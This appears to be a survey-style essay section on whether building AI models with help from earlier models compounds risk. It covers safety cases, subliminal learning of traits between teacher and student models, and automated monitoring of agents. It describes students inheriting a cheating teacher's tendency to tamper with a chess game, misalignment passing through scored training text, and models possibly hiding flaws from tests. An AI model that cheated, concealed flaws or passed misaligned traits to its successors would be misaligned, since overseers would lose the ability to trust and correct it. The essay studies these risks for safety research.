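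Agents like these need a test to measure improvement, but there may be no test for the most worrying failures. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when people have to judge the work instead, optimisation will concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is the same objection as the one to training on a probe, except that a human reviewer replaces the probe.

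### A safety case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. The month before, it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

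Arguing that it is safe to continue a training run is harder than arguing that a finished model is safe, because the model will keep changing after the argument is made. The developer would have to argue that nothing dangerous is likely to form before the next review, that the safeguards would contain the model if something did, and that somebody would notice in time to stop the run. Reviewing more often makes the first claim easier to defend but takes more work.

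The survey's loop could supply part of the evidence, because the developer has to state the acceptable range and the response beforehand. But most internal warning signs have so far been tested only on finished runs, so a case made today would have to rely mainly on containment and behavioural tests.

The claims also all have to be true at once. If a case needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even when every piece of research is correct, people or agents can combine the pieces into an assessment that is too confident.

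## How building on systems nobody understands could compound risk

A safety case covers one model at a time. Developers increasingly use each model to help build the next, so a flaw that they miss in one model could affect later ones too. The argument that this compounds risk has four steps:

1. Developers don't know the mechanisms inside their current models.
2. Those models write code, generate training data and judge outputs for their successors.
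3. A flaw can pass from a model to its successor without anyone noticing.
4. Each generation therefore adds to what developers have to check.

Different people have argued for different parts of this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, traces many of the risks of AI to its opacity, because developers who can't see why a model acts as it does can't predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, but doesn't discuss flaws passing from one generation of models to the next. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models get larger.

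Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It considers a future in which AI systems design and train their successors on their own. The rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. The essay also describes another possibility, in which the models are aligned well enough to find new solutions, or wise enough to stop. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to determine which is happening.

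### Is the gap widening?

Few people dispute that developers know little about how their models work internally. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By that estimate, they had found about 3% at most, and a list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them.

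It is hard to tell whether the gap between what AI systems can do and how well people understand them is widening, because capability and understanding have no common scale. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI systems can reliably complete doubles about every four months. Nobody has a similar measure for understanding. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and thought extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If he was right about both, developers would spend several years building on models they couldn't reliably diagnose.

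The gap could also narrow. If Cammarata's findings hold up, they would make neurons much easier to interpret. More capable models should also make better interpretability agents, provided people can check their explanations. It is fair to assume that people don't understand today's systems, but the claim that this ignorance will grow with every generation needs further evidence.

### How much of the work models already do

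Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This may be an underestimate, because Anthropic can't attribute every line and some of the rest is also machine-generated. But the figure counts all lines equally, and much of a company's code presumably has little to do with training the next model. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

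In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates AI's role in a task from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human involved). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in over 90% of the work, and didn't reach level 5 in any of it. Anthropic based this prototype index on its own records, such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it. The index also tracks only who did the work, and people may supervise a task without understanding the result.

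People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several old and new Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

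AI models also write training data and do judging, though the public figures cover these uses less. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The second step of the argument is therefore already partly true. Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted the stronger version, in which each Claude "could be built by the version before it", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

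### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best evidence that a flaw can pass unnoticed from one model to another comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, and in some cases the copy names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

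A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its preference for cats is $a$. Increasing the teacher's preference for cats by 2 raises $a$ by 2, which also raises its output on number prompts by 2. The student starts from the original weights and is trained to match the teacher's output on those prompts. Since both weights affect the output equally, training raises each by 1. The student gains half of the teacher's added preference for cats, although cats never appeared in its training data.

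More generally, let $\delta$ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting point it shares with the student. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step $\Delta$ to reduce its squared error on the teacher's outputs, with a suitably scaled learning rate $\eta$, then

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

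The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This is true of the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait passes on. It also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In a student with different initial weights, the weights that make it like cats may have no effect on the numbers it produces.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student's shared starting point matters, using small models from the Pythia, PolyPythias and OLMo families. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students were trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model.

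| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one matters a great deal. In the "both different" row, chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 2% of runs, so the effect is real. It was usually tiny, but the largest rise in that row was 61 points. A new generation that a developer trains from scratch is more like the lower rows, while several products fine-tuned from one base model are more like the top one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a teacher's bias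 acts like a direction added to its activations, and that learning this direction helps a student predict the teacher's unrelated text mainly when both are the same model.

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about how robust the effect is. They trained their student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also usually depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

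Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all 160 million weights of a Pythia model, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA. The two teams used different models and settings, and both findings could be correct for their own setups. Transfer that depends on the prompt is less reliable, but it also makes a trait easier to miss, because a tester who uses a different prompt may see nothing unusual.

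### Could a developer spot the signal?

A reader would see nothing about animals in the numbers, but they differ from an unbiased model's numbers. Tang and colleagues kept only how often the teacher used each number and drew numbers at random to match. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A developer with an unbiased model for comparison could look for such shifts, but a developer who didn't suspect the teacher might not have one.

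Testing the teacher's behaviour doesn't fully show what it will pass on either. In another set-up, Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give the teacher its preference. When the statements of preference came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on substantially less of its preference. The abilities to teach and to learn a preference also developed separately during pretraining. Some checkpoints were effective teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse.

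Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. In a chess task that a model could win only by tampering with the game, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. All these students shared a base model with their teachers.

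The results depended on the set-up. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a teacher model's ability to imitate a small random network, the student model learned nothing about the network's answers from the teacher's text alone. It made progress only when it also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens.

A model can also influence its successor by scoring the successor's training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which the student wrote its own training text and a misaligned teacher only scored it. The misalignment still passed to the student, even when the text was filtered.

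These results support the third step, but they don't show that inherited flaws grow. Dubiński and colleagues' student models always fell short of their teachers. In one experiment, the teacher counted letters correctly 95.2% of the time, the original model 27.3% and the student 59.8%, so the student gained about 48% of the teacher's advantage. If every later student gained the same share from its own teacher, less than 3% of the advantage would remain after five generations. For a flaw to last, something else would have to maintain it. A reward that models can obtain by cheating could maintain it, because training would encourage each generation to cheat.

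### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose each generation gains a lasting flaw with probability $p=0.1$, and checks catch a share $c$ of these flaws before the model helps to build the next. The chance that at least one flaw remains after $n$ generations is

$$1-\big(1-p\,(1-c)\big)^n$$

If checks catch half the flaws, each generation has a 95% chance of adding none. The chance that ten generations in a row add none is then $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one flaw is about 40%.

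| Checks | Chance that the tenth generation carries a flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Catch a third | 50% |
| Catch half | 40% |
| Catch nine in ten | 10% |
| Catch half, and each later generation removes an inherited flaw with probability one half | 10% |
| Catch nine in ten at first, then ten points less in each generation | 43% |

The figure of one third is similar to a real finding by Anthropic, that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. These were ordinary software bugs that had already got past the checks in place at the time, so Anthropic's figure may not apply to flaws in a model's behaviour.

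The first four rows assume that the chance of a new flaw and the catch rate stay the same, that generations are independent, and that flaws never disappear. Allowing flaws to be corrected changes the result most. If each generation offers a new chance to remove inherited flaws, the risk levels off near 10%, however many generations follow. That holds only if later checks differ from those the flaw has already passed. If every check misses the flaw for the same reason, the risk returns to 40%.

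The last row shows how a widening interpretability gap might raise risk. Developers start with excellent checks, but the checks work less well on each new model, and the final risk is about as high as if they had caught half the flaws in every model.

If flaws tend to occur together across generations, a developer can be less likely to have any flaws but have more of them when it does. In the extreme case where either all ten generations add a flaw or none does, the developer has only a 5% chance of having any flaws, but would then have ten to find.

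The risk in the first four rows accumulates but doesn't compound, because one flaw doesn't make another more likely. It would compound if a flawed model weakened the checks on its successors. But even if the first flaw disabled every later check, the expected number of flaws after ten generations would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. The argument would be stronger if flaws multiplied faster than this or did more damage as models became more capable. The illustration also leaves out how serious each flaw is, and most might be minor.

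### Can developers manage without understanding?

The fourth step is weaker than it may seem. A model trained from scratch inherits only what its predecessor passed on through the code, the data and the judgements, not the predecessor's circuits. Developers could therefore test the new model directly. Good behavioural tests would find many flaws whatever their origin, as they do in other products that nobody fully understands.

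Amodei replies that watching a model's behaviour to find out whether it deceives people is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but they aren't reliable. An honest model with a flaw can also pass tests that never trigger it. Testing the French-speaking student without using women's names, for example, would have found nothing. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a flaw, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 random test prompts will miss it.

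Developers can also contain a model so that a flaw they have missed does less harm. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor screened every action before it happened. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of harmful actions was caught without knowing how many got through. Containment also helps less with traits that other models inherit through training data, because the data have to leave the container to be useful.

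Amodei calls people's lack of understanding of AI essentially unprecedented for a technology. Steam engines are at least a partial precedent, since engineers built and improved them before thermodynamics explained how they worked. Those engineers could measure pressure and fuel use, learn from failures and make the next engine safer, and AI developers can do much the same. The comparison fails when a model hides a flaw or helps write its successor's tests, because a steam engine did neither and a burst boiler was obvious. The precedent supports careful use of systems that people don't understand, but it is less useful once those systems help check one another.

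Developers can also correct errors between generations. If they find that a teacher was biased, they can discard its data and retrain the student, or go back to an older model. Agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study may speed up correction, but only of failures that somebody can test for, so correction is weak protection against rare or deliberately hidden flaws.

### Risks of the remedy

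One could respond to the compounding argument by speeding up interpretability research or slowing down capability research. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if the leading laboratories in several countries could verify that the others had stopped too. Amodei doubts that companies will slow down voluntarily and puts more hope in speeding up interpretability, which has its own risks.

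Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and an internal check catches 50% of the flawed models with no false alarms. A model that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being flawed. A developer who believes the check catches 90% will put that chance at 1.1%, and may skip other safeguards. Nanda's worry about incomplete explanations applies here, because a developer can't infer what the remaining neurons do from a convincing account of most of them.

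Researchers can measure how often they catch flaws by planting some deliberately. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden problem and several others tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though planted flaws may be easier to find than those that form on their own. Amodei also wants developers to reserve interpretability for testing models, and to be very hesitant to train on its results.

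The survey also lists opportunity costs. Researchers who trace circuits aren't building behavioural tests or better containment, which might prevent more harm. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. The company considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

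Interpretability could take computing power from the other 94% instead of from other safety work. Skilled researchers are harder to find than computing power, but Amodei argues that academics and independent scientists can do much of the work without large amounts of it. Diverting resources to interpretability is a more serious problem if it occupies the few people who could design good tests for dangerous behaviour.

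Better knowledge of training could also speed up capability gains and leave less time for checking. Wang and Murfet made induction heads form earlier by giving more weight to repeated sequences, and a developer might use a similar method to make other useful abilities appear earlier. Companies have a reason to try this. Amodei says Anthropic will use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially where customers need explanations.

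Studies of training have so far shown little evidence of a large effect on capability. He et al. found that raising one learning rate made small models express learned knowledge sooner but hardly changed the final loss. Capability is also advancing quickly without an understanding of how networks learn. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world gains, but rewriting such code doesn't require an understanding of what the trained network has learned.

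The compounding argument depends on whether a discovery helps researchers check models more than it helps them make models more capable. A method that made training slightly faster but revealed most hidden flaws would be worth having. Developers could withhold results that mainly speed up training, but outside researchers then couldn't use those results to check the developers' models.
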